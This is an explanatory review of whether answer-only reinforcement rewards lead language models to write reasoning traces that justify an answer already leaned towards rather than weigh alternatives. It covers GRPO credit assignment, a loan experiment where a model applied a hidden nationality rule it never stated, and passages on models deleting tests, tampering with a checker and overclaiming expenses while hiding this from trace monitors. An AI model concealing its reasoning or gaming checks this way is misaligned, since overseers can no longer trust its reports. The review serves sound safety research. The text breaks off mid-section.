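# Whether answer-only rewards favor post-hoc justification in language models' reasoning traces

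## The argument and the terms it uses

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its reasoning before giving a final answer. Developers make such models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a program samples the model's responses, scores them, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. In much of this training, the score depends only on the final answer. One worry is that this favors reasoning that defends an answer the model was already likely to give over reasoning that might have changed it. The worry is strongest for moral questions, where almost any verdict can be defended fluently and the answer can't be checked by calculation.

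Take a standard case from medical ethics. A patient learns that she carries a gene variant that greatly raises her risk of cancer. Her sister has an even chance of carrying it too and does not know. The patient forbids the doctor to tell her. Should the doctor tell the sister anyway? The model must finish with "tell" or "do not tell". Two traces, both invented for illustration, might come before the same verdict. The first:

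> The doctor should tell the sister, because she may carry the variant and early screening could save her life. The patient objects, but confidentiality has always had exceptions when someone else is in danger. A doctor who kept quiet would share the blame for a cancer that a scan could have caught.

The second:

> The patient said no, and if people can't trust doctors to keep results private, they may stop taking these tests, which would hurt more families than this one. That is a strong reason to keep quiet, and it would be decisive if the disease had no treatment. But screening works here, the patient has twice refused to tell her sister herself, and the sister has no other way to find out, so the doctor should tell her.

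The first trace starts with the verdict and mentions the patient's objection only to dismiss it. In the second, the objection has weight, and changing one fact would have reversed the verdict. If the trainers have marked "tell" as correct, both responses earn full reward, because the reward depends only on the final answer, which is the same in both.

The first is a *justifying trace*, which gives reasons for the answer the model already leaned towards, in a way that cannot change that answer. The second is a *weighing trace*, in which the model considers the alternatives in a way that can change its answer. Tone is not enough to tell them apart. A model could produce the second passage, with all its concessions, on every run and never conclude "do not tell", in which case the passage would be a justifying trace. To find out, a researcher has to sample many responses, or alter the trace and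 see whether the answer changes. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) makes a related distinction. A trace is causally important if it reflects the process by which the model reached its answer, and verifiable if its explicit steps would lead an outside checker to the same answer. A trace can have either property without the other.

### Training on the answer alone

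Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a huge body of text. Much of the progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 came from a million-fold increase in this pretraining, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. Developers then shifted their effort towards reinforcement learning on top of the pretrained model. In a December 2025 review of the year, quoted by Willison (2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called one version of it the "de facto new major stage" of training. That version uses verifiable rewards, which are scores that a program can compute by itself, for instance by comparing a number with the known solution or by running code.

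An *answer-only reward* is a training score that depends only on the model's final answer, not on the *reasoning trace*, the text the model writes before that answer (often called the chain of thought). *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) defines it formally as a reward r(τ) that depends only on the final token of τ, the whole sequence of prompt, trace and answer. For the question about the sister, r = 1 if the response ends in "tell" and r = 0 otherwise, whatever the trace contains.

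*GRPO*, short for group relative policy optimization, is a common training algorithm that uses such scores. It samples a group of responses to one prompt and computes each response's *advantage*, which is its score minus the group's average. If six of eight responses end in "tell", the average reward is 0.75, so those six each have an advantage of +0.25 and the other two each have −0.75. GRPO divides these figures by the group's standard deviation to put different prompts on the same scale. It then makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely.

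Many training runs use a *KL penalty*, which lowers the reward as the model's output distribution moves away from that of the *reference model*, the model from which reinforcement learning starts. The penalty is based on Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Training therefore favors a response that the reference model would almost never write only if its extra reward outweighs the penalty.

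A model's *leaning* is the answer it would most probably give before writing any trace. The *overturn rate*, a, is how often weighing leads the model away from a leaning that would have earned the reward. The *correction rate*, b, is how often weighing leads it from a leaning that would not have earned the reward to an answer that does. In the example above, a model that leans towards "tell" but switches to "do not tell" after weighing loses its point. If the trainers had marked "do not tell" as correct, the same switch would have earned the point.

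### Motivated reasoning and faithfulness

*The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (Howe and Carroll, 2025) applies the psychological term *motivated reasoning* to language models, drawing on Ziva Kunda's 1990 work. Motivated reasoning occurs when a reasoner works towards a desired outcome, for example by stressing the reasons for it and playing down the reasons against it. Applying the term to a model does not require claiming that the model has desires, only that its conclusion was fixed in advance and its reasoning is steered towards that conclusion.

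*Faithfulness*, a separate property, is the degree to which a trace describes what produced the answer. In April 2025 the AI company Anthropic illustrated it with a student who receives a note before an exam saying that the answer is A. The student's explanation for choosing A is faithful if it includes the note as part of the reason, and unfaithful if it gives a line of reasoning that leaves the note out.

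Howe and Carroll argue that faithfulness and motivated reasoning vary independently. They describe faithfulness as whether the model "says what it thinks", and motivated reasoning as whether it "thinks what it wants to think". A trace that accurately reports the biased process behind an answer is both faithful and motivated. A careful, even-handed trace is unfaithful if it has little to do with the model's actual computation, even though the reasoning it shows is sound.

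A third trace about the sister might read, "Disclosure seems right, so the task is to find the best grounds for it." An overseer who reads it learns how the model reached its verdict, but the model still hasn't really tested that verdict. Making every trace perfectly honest therefore would not refute the selection argument, which concerns how the model arrives at its answers and only indirectly how well it reports on them. A justifying trace can be candid, but it is unfaithful when it presents its reasons as what decided the answer, although the model's leaning had already decided it.

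### The premises

The selection argument has five premises.

1. The reward depends on the final answer and on nothing in the trace.
2. The training update credits or blames the whole response, so a rewarded answer makes the trace that came with it more likely as well.
3. On many questions one answer is already likely before the model has written any trace.
4. On such questions justifying traces earn the reward at least as often as weighing traces do.
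5. The reference model already writes justifications readily, and the KL penalty keeps the trained model near that habit.

The conclusion is that justifying traces keep their share of the model's output or increase it.

Premises 1 and 2 describe the algorithm, and they are true by construction when the reward depends only on the final answer. In practice, trainers often add a small reward for correct formatting, and some penalise length, which makes the reward depend partly on the trace. Neither adjustment distinguishes post-hoc justification from deliberation, although a length penalty may well favour whichever is shorter.

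The other three premises are about particular models and questions, and any of them can be false. A model asked to multiply two six-digit numbers has no leaning worth defending, so premise 3 is false in that case and the argument fails. The argument depends most on premise 4. If justifying traces earn the reward more often than weighing traces, training raises their share. If the two kinds earn it equally often, the reward favors neither, and their proportions stay the same apart from chance. If weighing traces earn it more often, training reduces justification, and a KL penalty can at most slow the decline. The same penalty would also resist a rise in justification, so premise 5 supports the word "keep" in the conclusion but not "increase".

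The argument relies on selection among samples, so it does not assume that a model intends to mislead anyone or prefers its first thoughts. The selection would work the same way if nobody read the traces.

### Where the argument comes from

The five premises come from several sources, none of which combines them all. The oldest piece is about human beings and comes from Astral Codex Ten's blog essay *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning*. Someone who takes a trip to Lion Country and gets mauled should become less inclined to plan such trips, and reinforcement learning in the brain does that job well. But seeing a lion is also unpleasant, and if the visual cortex learned from pleasure and pain in the same way, it would learn not to recognise lions. Brains therefore need some regions that reinforcement shapes and others that it leaves alone. The essay conjectures that motivated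 reasoning happens when beliefs are formed partly in the regions that reinforcement shapes. On this account, a person who suspects a tax problem and avoids opening the budgeting program has learned to avoid it from the discomfort of looking. The essay credits a dialogue between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, two writers on AI risk, and Roko Mijic's phrase "ugh field" for the avoided topic.

A commenter quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Motivated Reasoning And Reinforcement Learning* says that part of the brain's visual system is rewarded when something scary or exciting happens, not when life goes well, so that region is rewarded for noticing a lion. Answer-only training gives a language model no such second signal, so a trace gets no reward for including the strongest objection to disclosure.

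The second source is a pair of 2025 posts on LessWrong, a forum where AI safety researchers discuss unfinished work. In *Do models say what they learn?*, Arditi and colleagues (2025) described a model that learned to approve loans by nationality without ever giving nationality as a reason. They remarked that training can hardly reinforce a way of stating reasons that never appears in the samples, and premise 5 generalises that remark. A commenter suggested that the trace merely supplied excuses for a decision the model had already made, which is premise 3. *Vestigial reasoning in RL* (2025) then gave a general account of the loan result. It compared reinforcement learning to evolution, which leaves useless organs behind. Text that accompanies rewarded answers becomes more likely, whether or not it helped produce them. The post covers premises 1 and 2 and the part of premise 5 about the model's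 starting habits. But the vestigial text it describes has no function, and such text need not be one-sided.

Howe and Carroll contribute the idea of one-sidedness. They put no training pressure on the trace, and when its instructions conflicted with what the reward had taught it, their model wrote more motivated reasoning as training went on. In their experiments, though, the fixed conclusion came from training, whereas the selection argument starts from a conclusion that the model leaned towards beforehand. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) is closer to the selection argument on this point, with its hypothesis that a model may commit to an answer on reading the prompt and then generate a justification for it.

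Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) come closest to the whole argument in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*. They study models that commit to an answer early and spend the rest of the trace rationalising it, and they conclude that answer-only training amplifies this tendency. They explain the outcome using two factors. "Reasoning utility", the subject of premise 4, is the gap in accuracy between traces in which confidence builds gradually and traces in which it is high from the start. "Reasoning accessibility" is how likely the model is to write the gradual kind early in training, which corresponds to the first half of premise 5. Their training tasks cover arithmetic, mathematics and science, but not moral questions. The training formula they start from includes a KL term, but their explanation doesn't depend on it. *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*,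 by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, is less closely related. It gives a theoretical account of how training on outcomes leads models to simple shortcuts that fail on unfamiliar tasks.

### The case for expecting honest work

Someone could accept premises 1 and 2 and expect the reverse. Arditi and colleagues set out that expectation before reporting their own result. Spelling out the steps could help a model reach correct answers reliably, and training reinforces chains of reasoning that do so. The reward gives the model no incentive to conceal or distort its thinking, so it might be expected to use the scratchpad to work the problem out. Someone who holds this view could point out that models trained on mathematics learn to notice their own mistakes in the trace and go back, and that models that learn to cheat on coding tasks often write the plan down in plain words. They could also cite Karpathy,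 who described problem-solving strategies that appear spontaneously under verifiable rewards.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove the expectation under one assumption. If logically correct traces lead to correct answers more often than flawed ones do, GRPO gives the correct traces a positive advantage on average and the flawed ones a negative advantage, even though the reward depends only on the answer. The assumption looks like the reverse of premise 4, but Wen and colleagues divide traces by whether the logic is accurate and complete, while in the selection argument the division is by whether the reasoning could have led to a different answer. The first trace about the sister contains no glaring error of logic, so training that penalizes flawed logic might not penalize it.

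*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* reaches a similar result, under a condition on the training data, for a task in which the model must follow a chain of links from a given starting point to its end. Premise 3 fails by design because no model of the kind studied can find the end in a single step. A model can, however, answer the question about the sister in one word.

Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University who also works for Anthropic and belonged to its original reasoning-model team, is more pessimistic. He told Quanta Magazine (*Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, 2026) that he doubts reinforcement learning gives models an incentive to write faithful traces. "Maybe it will," he said, but he put the chances at "not very high". This is an expert's hunch from an interview, and it concerns whether traces are faithful, not whether the unreported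 reasoning would be biased.

*Vestigial reasoning in RL* gives a reason to suspect that answer-only rewards favor post-hoc justification. Early in training, traces that state the right consideration tend to come with the right answer, so reinforcement makes them more common. Once the model can find the answer without writing anything down, traces earn the same reward whether or not they state the real reason, so training no longer favors stating it. This could still be true even if traces become easier to monitor. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that answer-based training makes traces easier to monitor only with some kinds of training data, and links the gains to sharper output distributions and closer attention to the prompt rather than to stronger dependence on the trace.

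## How one reward for the answer reaches every token of the trace

Premises 1 and 2 describe the training algorithm, and a short derivation shows how a score for one word, "tell", changes all the sentences before it.

Write π(y) for the probability that the model answers a given prompt with the response y, and r(y) for the reward that y earns. Training tries to raise the expected reward J = Σ π(y) r(y), where the sum runs over every response the model could write. Changing the model's parameters changes J only through π, so the gradient of J, the direction of parameter change that raises it fastest, is Σ r(y) ∇π(y). Nobody can add up a term for every possible response. But ∇π(y) equals π(y) ∇log π(y), which turns the sum into an average over responses that the model itself samples:

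∇J = E[ r(y) ∇log π(y) ]

The model writes one token at a time, so π(y) is a product of token probabilities and log π(y) is a sum with one term per token. The same reward r(y) multiplies every term in that sum, from the first token of the trace to the last token of the answer.

Trainers also subtract a baseline b, usually the average reward. This costs nothing, because the probabilities of all responses add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so their gradients add up to zero and any constant multiple of them vanishes from the average. With rewards of 0 and 1 and no baseline, right responses would push the model and wrong ones would do nothing. With a baseline, right responses become more likely and wrong ones less likely:

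∇J = E[ (r(y) − b) × Σₜ ∇log π(token t | prompt and earlier tokens) ]

*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents this estimator under its classical name, REINFORCE. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) states the consequence for GRPO, which is that each token's advantage equals the advantage of the whole response, regardless of the token's position. In the justifying trace about the sister, the clause that dismisses the patient's objection therefore gets the same multiplier as the final "tell".

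Working out which actions deserve credit for a late reward is an old problem in reinforcement learning, called credit assignment. In reasoning models, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts it, "one final reward supervises many tokens." The problem is old, but its scale is new. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) notes that the celebrated game-playing systems took between 250 and 3,000 actions per game, while a long conversation with a language model can easily exceed 10,000 tokens.

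### A group of eight

In GRPO the group's mean reward serves as the baseline, so the advantage of response i is:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

When every response is either right or wrong, the formula depends only on whether a response is right and on how many responses are right and wrong. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) shows that with n₊ right responses and n₋ wrong ones, each right response gets an advantage of √(n₋/n₊) and each wrong one gets −√(n₊/n₋).

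Suppose the trainers have marked "tell" as correct and the model writes eight responses to the question about the sister. Five contain justifying traces, and all five end in "tell". Three contain weighing traces, and two of those end in "tell" and one in "do not tell". With seven of the eight responses right, the mean reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.331. Each right response therefore scores 0.125/0.331 = +0.38, and the wrong one scores −0.875/0.331 = −2.65. The scores of the justifying traces add up to +1.89, and those of the weighing traces add up to 0.38 + 0.38 − 2.65 = −1.89.

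If the trainers instead mark "do not tell" as correct and the eight responses stay the same, the signs swap. If the model had written a different group, in which two of the three weighing traces reached "do not tell", those two would get +1.73 each and the other six responses −0.58 each, and the balance would shift further towards weighing.

| Group of eight | Right / wrong | Each right response | Each wrong response | Justifying traces, sum | Weighing traces, sum |
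|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Tell" is correct; one weighing trace ends in "do not tell" | 7 / 1 | +0.38 | −2.65 | +1.89 | −1.89 |
| Same responses; "do not tell" is correct | 1 / 7 | +2.65 | −0.38 | −1.89 | +1.89 |
| "Do not tell" is correct; two weighing traces reach it | 2 / 6 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −2.89 | +2.89 |
| All eight right | 8 / 0 | 0 | none | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, every response's reward equals the average, so the reward doesn't push the model in any direction. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* makes the same point about a reward that is never given, where the gradient is always zero. A model that already gives the marked answer every time therefore learns nothing more from that question, and the reward doesn't change the style of its trace.

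The advantages in a group always add up to zero, so one kind of trace gains exactly what the other loses. We can see the effect on the model by treating the choice between the two kinds of trace as a single decision made in its opening words. Chen, Li and colleagues use a simplified update that multiplies the probability of each option by exp(η × its average advantage), where η is the step size, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If the model initially writes justifying traces five times in eight, or 62.5%, and η is 0.1, an update on the group in the first row raises their share to 64.8%, while an update on the group in the third row lowers it to 58.8%.

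How strongly training pushes on a response depends on how often the model is already right. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) analyzes GRPO's weights and finds that training penalizes wrong answers more than it reinforces right ones when the success rate is above one half, and does the opposite below it. In the first row, a wrong response is penalized seven times as strongly as a right one is reinforced. When the model already favors the marked answer, most of the learning therefore comes from the rare responses that give a different one.

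GRPO's usual formula also divides each response's contribution by its length. With equal advantages, each token in a 600-token trace gets a third of the weight of a token in a 200-token trace. Weighing traces are probably longer on average. If so, each of their tokens gets less weight, whether the advantage is positive or negative.

### Noise and bias

The weighing traces in the first row lost because one of them ended in the wrong answer. If a justifying trace had ended in the wrong answer instead, the justifying traces would have lost. For a fixed prompt, giving credit to the whole response, as Premise 2 describes, does not by itself make whatever text the model happens to write more likely.

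If the model might write "but" or "and" at some point in a trace, and the chance of reward is the same after either word, then the average of (r − b) is also the same after each and factors out of the expected update. The remaining factor is the sum of the gradients of the next-token probabilities, which is zero because those probabilities always add up to 1. A token that makes no difference to the chance of reward therefore gets an expected update of zero, even though a single sample can push its probability up or down.

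This holds in the group of eight. Suppose both kinds of trace are equally reliable, so the one wrong answer is equally likely to come from any of the eight responses. Three times in eight it comes from a weighing trace, and the justifying traces gain 1.89. Five times in eight it comes from a justifying trace, and they lose 1.13. The average change is 0.375 × 1.89 − 0.625 × 1.13, which is zero up to rounding. In the simplified update, the share of justifying traces rises to 64.8% in the first case and falls to 61.1% in the second, so on average it stays at 62.5%.

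Wang and colleagues would object that GRPO rewards lucky guesses as much as sound reasoning. They write the chance of a right answer as p + (1 − p)g, where p is the chance that the model reasons its way to the answer and g is the chance that it gets the answer right when that reasoning fails. For a question with two possible answers, g is about one half. If the model reasons successfully on 20% of its attempts and guesses on the rest, it is right 60% of the time, and two thirds of those right answers are guesses, which earn the same advantage as reasoned answers. The problem extends beyond multiple choice, since by their count 56% of the problems in a standard set of 7,500 mathematics questions have answers from a small, guessable set.

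But wrong guesses also affect training. With an average reward of 0.6, a reasoned answer scores 0.4 above the baseline, and a guess, which is right half the time, scores 0.1 below it on average. Training therefore still moves against guessing, though noisily. Wang and colleagues propose an estimator called SignBalance, which gives every right response the same fixed weight and scales the wrong ones so that the group's weights still sum to zero. On a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, it raised average accuracy across eight mathematics benchmarks to 36.6%, from 34.2% with GRPO. Accuracy rose on some tests whose answers come from a small set and fell three points on MATH-500, whose answers don't. SignBalance would not change which kind of trace training favors in the group of eight. If c is the fixed weight, the sums become +5c and −5c, with the same signs and proportions as before,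 because the method only alters how much each group counts relative to others.

When the label agrees with the model's leaning, a trace that defends the leaning is right every time, unlike a guess, so no wrong answers lower its average reward. How much this matters depends on the reward gap between the two kinds of trace, which premise 2 does not specify.

An effect that is zero on average can still be nonzero in a particular run. Groups are small, so the wrong answers in a run may fall mostly on weighing traces by chance, and training will then make those traces less common. Such losses can be hard to recover, because the algorithm can only reinforce what the model samples. Clay and colleagues tested this by rewarding models only when they produced one exact film quotation. Qwen2-7B, which produced it about 3.5% of the time before training, made no progress for forty steps and then learned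 it. Qwen3-1.7B, which started at about 0.5%, never learned it. If chance reduces a style of trace to a fraction of a percent of samples, the model may likewise fail to relearn it.

GRPO also includes a clipping rule that, by design, keeps its updates from averaging to zero. The rule ignores further gains once a token's probability has risen past a set multiple of its old value, such as 1.2 times, so that no batch moves the model too far. A token that starts at 50% can therefore rise to 60%, while one that starts at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that clipping amplifies habits from pretraining even when the reward carries no information. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on randomly assigned rewards, its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 with true rewards. Over the same kind of training, the share of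 responses in which the model reasoned in program code without running it rose from 65% to more than 90%.

Other researchers dispute parts of this. Chen, Li and colleagues find that clipping gives the model no useful learning signal and so can't explain better scores, although it does make the output more deterministic. Park and colleagues prove that, with random rewards, the cap on increases makes a model's choices less varied and the cap on decreases makes them more varied. The result holds because pretrained models put most of their probability on a few tokens. Shao and colleagues often saw no gains in Llama and OLMo models, although Chen, Li and colleagues did report gains for Llama. Clay and colleagues find that random rewards can sharpen what a model already does when the prompts are a narrow set of mathematics questions, but make its output more random and its abilities worse when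 the prompts are a broad mix.

The code habit matters for the selection argument because it spread even though random rewards cannot have favored it. In the same way, a model that begins by writing mostly justifying traces might come to write them almost always, even if justification never earned extra reward. This extrapolates from mathematics and from an extreme kind of reward, and informative rewards could easily overwhelm the effect. But the spread of the code habit does mean that "noise, on average zero" describes the textbook gradient better than it describes GRPO.

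The zero also holds only for each prompt separately, and all prompts share the same parameters. If quick, one-sided traces earn more reward on a large batch of easy questions, the update that encourages them may also change how the model writes about the sister.

An experiment on a related problem suggests that training pressure on the output can easily affect the trace too. The research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* reports training Qwen3-4B on puzzles with REINFORCE while penalizing a word only in the final output. In one puzzle, the model had to work out which objects set off a detector and explain its answer without the word "detector". In some runs, the word also disappeared from the trace. In another task, the model could succeed only by reading the answer from a file or tampering with the checker. When penalized for writing "ground truth" in its output, it almost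 stopped writing the phrase in its trace but kept cheating.

The note offers two explanations. The same parameters write both the trace and the output, so a habit learned in one carries over to the other. Later tokens also depend on earlier ones, so a trace that avoids the word makes an output that avoids it more likely, and is reinforced for doing so. In a comment, one of the note's authors writes the update as r × (g_trace + g_output), where each g is the gradient for that part of the response. The penalty is part of r, so it multiplies both gradients. The author suggests leaving the penalty out of the trace's term, which would remove the second effect. The experiments instead used separate models for the trace and the output, which sometimes kept the word in the trace, though results varied a lot between runs.

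*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, a later conference paper, reports the same two mechanisms, along with remedies that improve both monitoring and task performance. Commenters on the original note objected that a 4-billion-parameter model may barely distinguish its trace from its answer. They also noted that the cheating took little or no reasoning, so a larger model on a harder task might behave differently.

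### The loan experiment

The remaining way whole-trace credit can affect a trace is through habits that were useful early in training but not later. The clearest example is the loan experiment by Andy Arditi and colleagues. In *Do models say what they learn?*, they gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, short descriptions of people applying for a $5,000 loan, listing each applicant's age, gender, education, occupation, nationality, income and expenses. They told the model to act as a loan officer, judge whether the applicant would repay, and write its reasoning before recommending "approve" or "reject". The hidden rule was that Canadians should get the loan and Americans should not.

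The model trained with GRPO on groups of eight responses. It learned the rule within about 150 steps and followed it on 99.5% of 2,000 new applications. Its traces never gave nationality as a reason. The words "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 43.9% of them, compared with 42.8% before training, almost always in an opening summary of the applicant.

The model also began to judge the same facts differently in its traces. Arditi and colleagues gave it two loan applications from a 65-year-old man earning $63,265 and spending $64,355 a year, identical except for nationality. When the man was Canadian, the model called the $1,090 shortfall a minor concern and the loan small compared with his income. When he was American, it called the same shortfall a high risk of default and the same loan a significant portion of his income, and the verdicts differed accordingly.

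To test whether the trace affected the recommendation, the researchers took 1,200 responses whose traces never mentioned nationality, switched the nationality in the prompt, left the trace unchanged and had the model give its recommendation again. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same, so the model mostly followed its trace even when the hidden rule now called for the opposite recommendation.

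The trace does influence the recommendation, but it doesn't weigh the case for and against the applicant. Nationality biases the trace from its first sentences, and the recommendation follows from the biased text. An answer can therefore depend on a trace that never had a chance of changing the verdict. A commenter on the post compared such a trace to a cache, where the model stores a decision and later looks it up, because reading the decision off hundreds of words of reasoning is easier than ignoring them to find one word in the prompt. At the commenter's suggestion, Arditi ran the test again and let the model add to the frozen trace before answering. This time, 75% of recommendations stayed the same. When he deleted the second half of each trace and let the model write the rest, only about 37% did. In one case the model had argued that an applicant's finances were precarious, and after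 the nationality switch it added a sentence about a relatively high income and approved the loan.

Arditi and colleagues then tried other hidden rules, based on gender, age, education, occupation or net income. The model learned all but one, a rule that favored applicants with only a high school degree. With training, the traces gave the real criterion as a reason more often for some rules and less often for others, and the researchers could partly explain the difference. For each rule, they checked how using the criterion in the trace correlated with giving the rewarded answer in the untrained model. Where the correlation was positive, training tended to make the reason more common, and where it was negative, less common. This happens because the reward credits the whole response, which strengthens reasons that initially appear more often with right answers.

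The rule that approved applicants with *negative* net income is unusual. The trained model's traces constantly mentioned income, so the judge, another language model that read each trace separately, counted the criterion as openly used. But the traces reversed what income implied, treating a surplus of $90 a year as a sign that the applicant could barely cope and a deficit of $940 as nothing to worry about. Only someone who compared traces across applicants would have noticed.

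These are preliminary results from one model, whose earlier training in good behavior may have made it less likely to cite nationality at all. The rules were trivial to apply, and the reward fixed the conclusion, as in Howe and Carroll's experiments. The experiment strongly supports premise 2 but supports premise 3 only by analogy.

### Vestigial reasoning

Caleb Biddulph's explanation, in *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, is that the model may learn to apply the rule explicitly, in the trace, or implicitly, in the computation that produces the answer, and whichever it learns first earns the reward. Once nearly every response is right, the advantages shrink towards zero, so the traces change little after that.

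Biddulph predicted that the trained model would not need its trace, and Arditi tested this by making the model begin its response with the recommendation. The model followed the hidden rule 73.6% of the time under the original instructions and 81.3% under instructions that asked for only the recommendation. Biddulph concluded that the reasoning was vestigial and attributed the drop from 99.5% to the unfamiliar format.

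The figures are more mixed than that. The dataset contains equal numbers of Canadians and Americans, so chance is 50%, and 73.6% is about halfway between chance and the trained model's score. The model can apply much of the rule without a trace, but it does better with one. This fits the view of the trace as a cache better than the view of it as a useless organ.

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* avoids the problem of the unfamiliar format by training separate models to answer directly, without a trace. On tasks where the traces of ordinary trained models were neither causally important nor verifiable, these models improved about as much, and final accuracies differed by about five percentage points on average. On those tasks, the reward had been training the models to produce the answer, and it reinforced the trace along with it.

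One reader of Biddulph's post expected a length penalty to remove most useless text. Biddulph agreed that it probably would, but he thought that in the loan task the model would then end up writing no trace at all. Another reader asked about problems that no model can solve in a single step, such as a twenty-line proof. Biddulph answered that a model might come to work out five lines at a time internally and still write out all twenty. That is a guess, and even if it is right, much of the trace would still be needed to reach the answer.

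A third commenter reported an experiment relevant to both sides. A model filed expense claims, received more reward for claiming more, and was penalized for openly planning to lie. It learned to overclaim while writing innocent-looking traces, and it kept overclaiming when the commenter deleted the trace. But the commenter had not been able to build a task in which the misbehavior needed planning and still went undetected by the monitor.

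The disagreement is about whether the task needs the trace. The sister's case allows a one-word answer, so it is closer to the loans than to the proof. But a model may need more than one step to combine the facts that the patient refused twice, that screening works, and that the sister has no other source of information.

### Rewards that depend on more than the answer

The derivation assumed premise 1, a reward that ignores the trace. Published recipes seldom satisfy this premise throughout training. *Open-weight training practices and implications for CoT monitorability* (2025) reviews the training of six open-weight models and finds several kinds of departure from it.

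Formatting rewards are the most common and the least important. The loan experiment gave up to 1 point for correct tags and a valid answer, on top of 2 for the right recommendation. Once every response has the right format, they all earn that point. Rewards of 3 and 1 then give the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0, because subtracting the mean removes the constant and dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. The group of eight would again have advantages of +0.38 and −2.65. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025, was also rewarded for keeping its trace in one language, which doesn't obviously favor either kind of trace. Kimi K2's developers penalized length so heavily that its reasoning is at most a paragraph long.

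Other departures concern the content of the trace. In DeepSeek-R1's last training stage, one model scored harmlessness from both the trace and the answer, while another scored helpfulness from the answer alone. MiniMax-M1's developers trained its traces heavily on scores from a grader model, and it learned to raise those scores by writing at greater length, so they had to keep recalibrating the grader. The published accounts of Qwen3, GLM-4.5 and Llama Nemotron don't make clear whether graders were given the trace. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen3's developers also filtered the example traces it learned from, dropping those that showed guesswork or whose reasoning did not match the answer. This filtering isn't a reward, but it changes the model's habits before the reward acts on them.

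When a grader sees the trace, the selection argument does not apply unchanged, because two responses with the same verdict can earn different scores. A grader that rewards balance would score the passage about the sister that takes the patient's refusal seriously higher than the one that opens with the verdict. But the grader sees one response at a time and can judge it only by tone, so this reward could produce traces that justify a verdict but sound as if they are weighing the options.

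Biddulph discusses a warning of this kind from OpenAI's work on coding tasks. Under answer-only rewards, a model that had learned to pass by deleting the tests briefly said it would do so, then did it. When OpenAI added a monitor that penalized such statements in the trace, the model wrote a long apparent attempt to solve the problem, then deleted the tests with barely a hint that it would. Training reinforced the honest-looking work because it appeared in traces that scored well.

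Some developers try to keep graders from seeing the trace for this reason, but they don't always succeed. In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (2026), OpenAI restated its policy against scoring traces directly and disclosed that it had accidentally done so in some training runs for GPT-5.4 Thinking and several smaller or faster models, but not GPT-5.5. It found no clear loss in how well the traces could be monitored, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes similar errors at Anthropic, one of which exposed about 8% of traces to the reward function and affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A one-sided trace from one of these models is therefore ambiguous evidence about answer-only rewards, because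 some of the model's training also scored traces.

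## Whether the answer is settled before the trace is written

Crediting the whole response can favor justification only if the model has an answer to justify. Premise 3 is that, on many questions, one answer is already likely before the model writes any trace. Researchers test for this in three ways, which sometimes give conflicting results for the same model on the same task.

### Measuring a leaning

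The simplest test is to ask the same questions with and without a trace. Most papers compare the accuracy of the two runs, which can hide changes in individual answers. Suppose a model gets 86% of a set of two-choice questions right either way. The traces may have changed none of its answers, or they may have corrected the 14% it had wrong and made another 14% wrong, changing 28% of its answers. Comparing the answers question by question distinguishes these cases.

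A researcher can also cut a trace short and make the model answer by closing the reasoning and adding a phrase like "Therefore, the final answer is". Cutting before the first sentence shows the model's initial leaning, and cutting after each sentence shows when the answer changes. The added phrase is an intervention, so the method finds the answer the model would give if stopped at that point, which it might have revised had it continued.

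At each token, every layer of a language model computes a long list of numbers, its activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts something from those numbers, in this case the model's eventual answer. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, built probes from the activations at the last token before the trace. They averaged the activations over the questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction in activation space, and the probe scores a new question by how closely its activations point that way.

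Each probe's reported AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen "yes" question a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" question. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

### Five small models on four tasks

Cox and colleagues tested five instruction-tuned models, trained to follow requests but not to reason at length. The models had between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters and answered four kinds of yes-or-no question. In Anachronisms, they judged whether a sentence mixes historical periods, as when a soldier at Iwo Jima speaks into his iPhone. Sports Understanding tested whether they could tell if a statement about sport is plausible, and Logical Deduction whether they could tell if a conclusion follows from the described order of a few objects. In Social Chemistry, they judged whether conduct is acceptable, from descriptions as short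 as "telling on people".

The researchers also altered the traces of 50 correct responses for each model and task. In one test, they replaced each trace with three dots. In the other, GPT-5 made small edits that turned the reasoning toward the opposite answer without stating it. The ranges below cover the five models.

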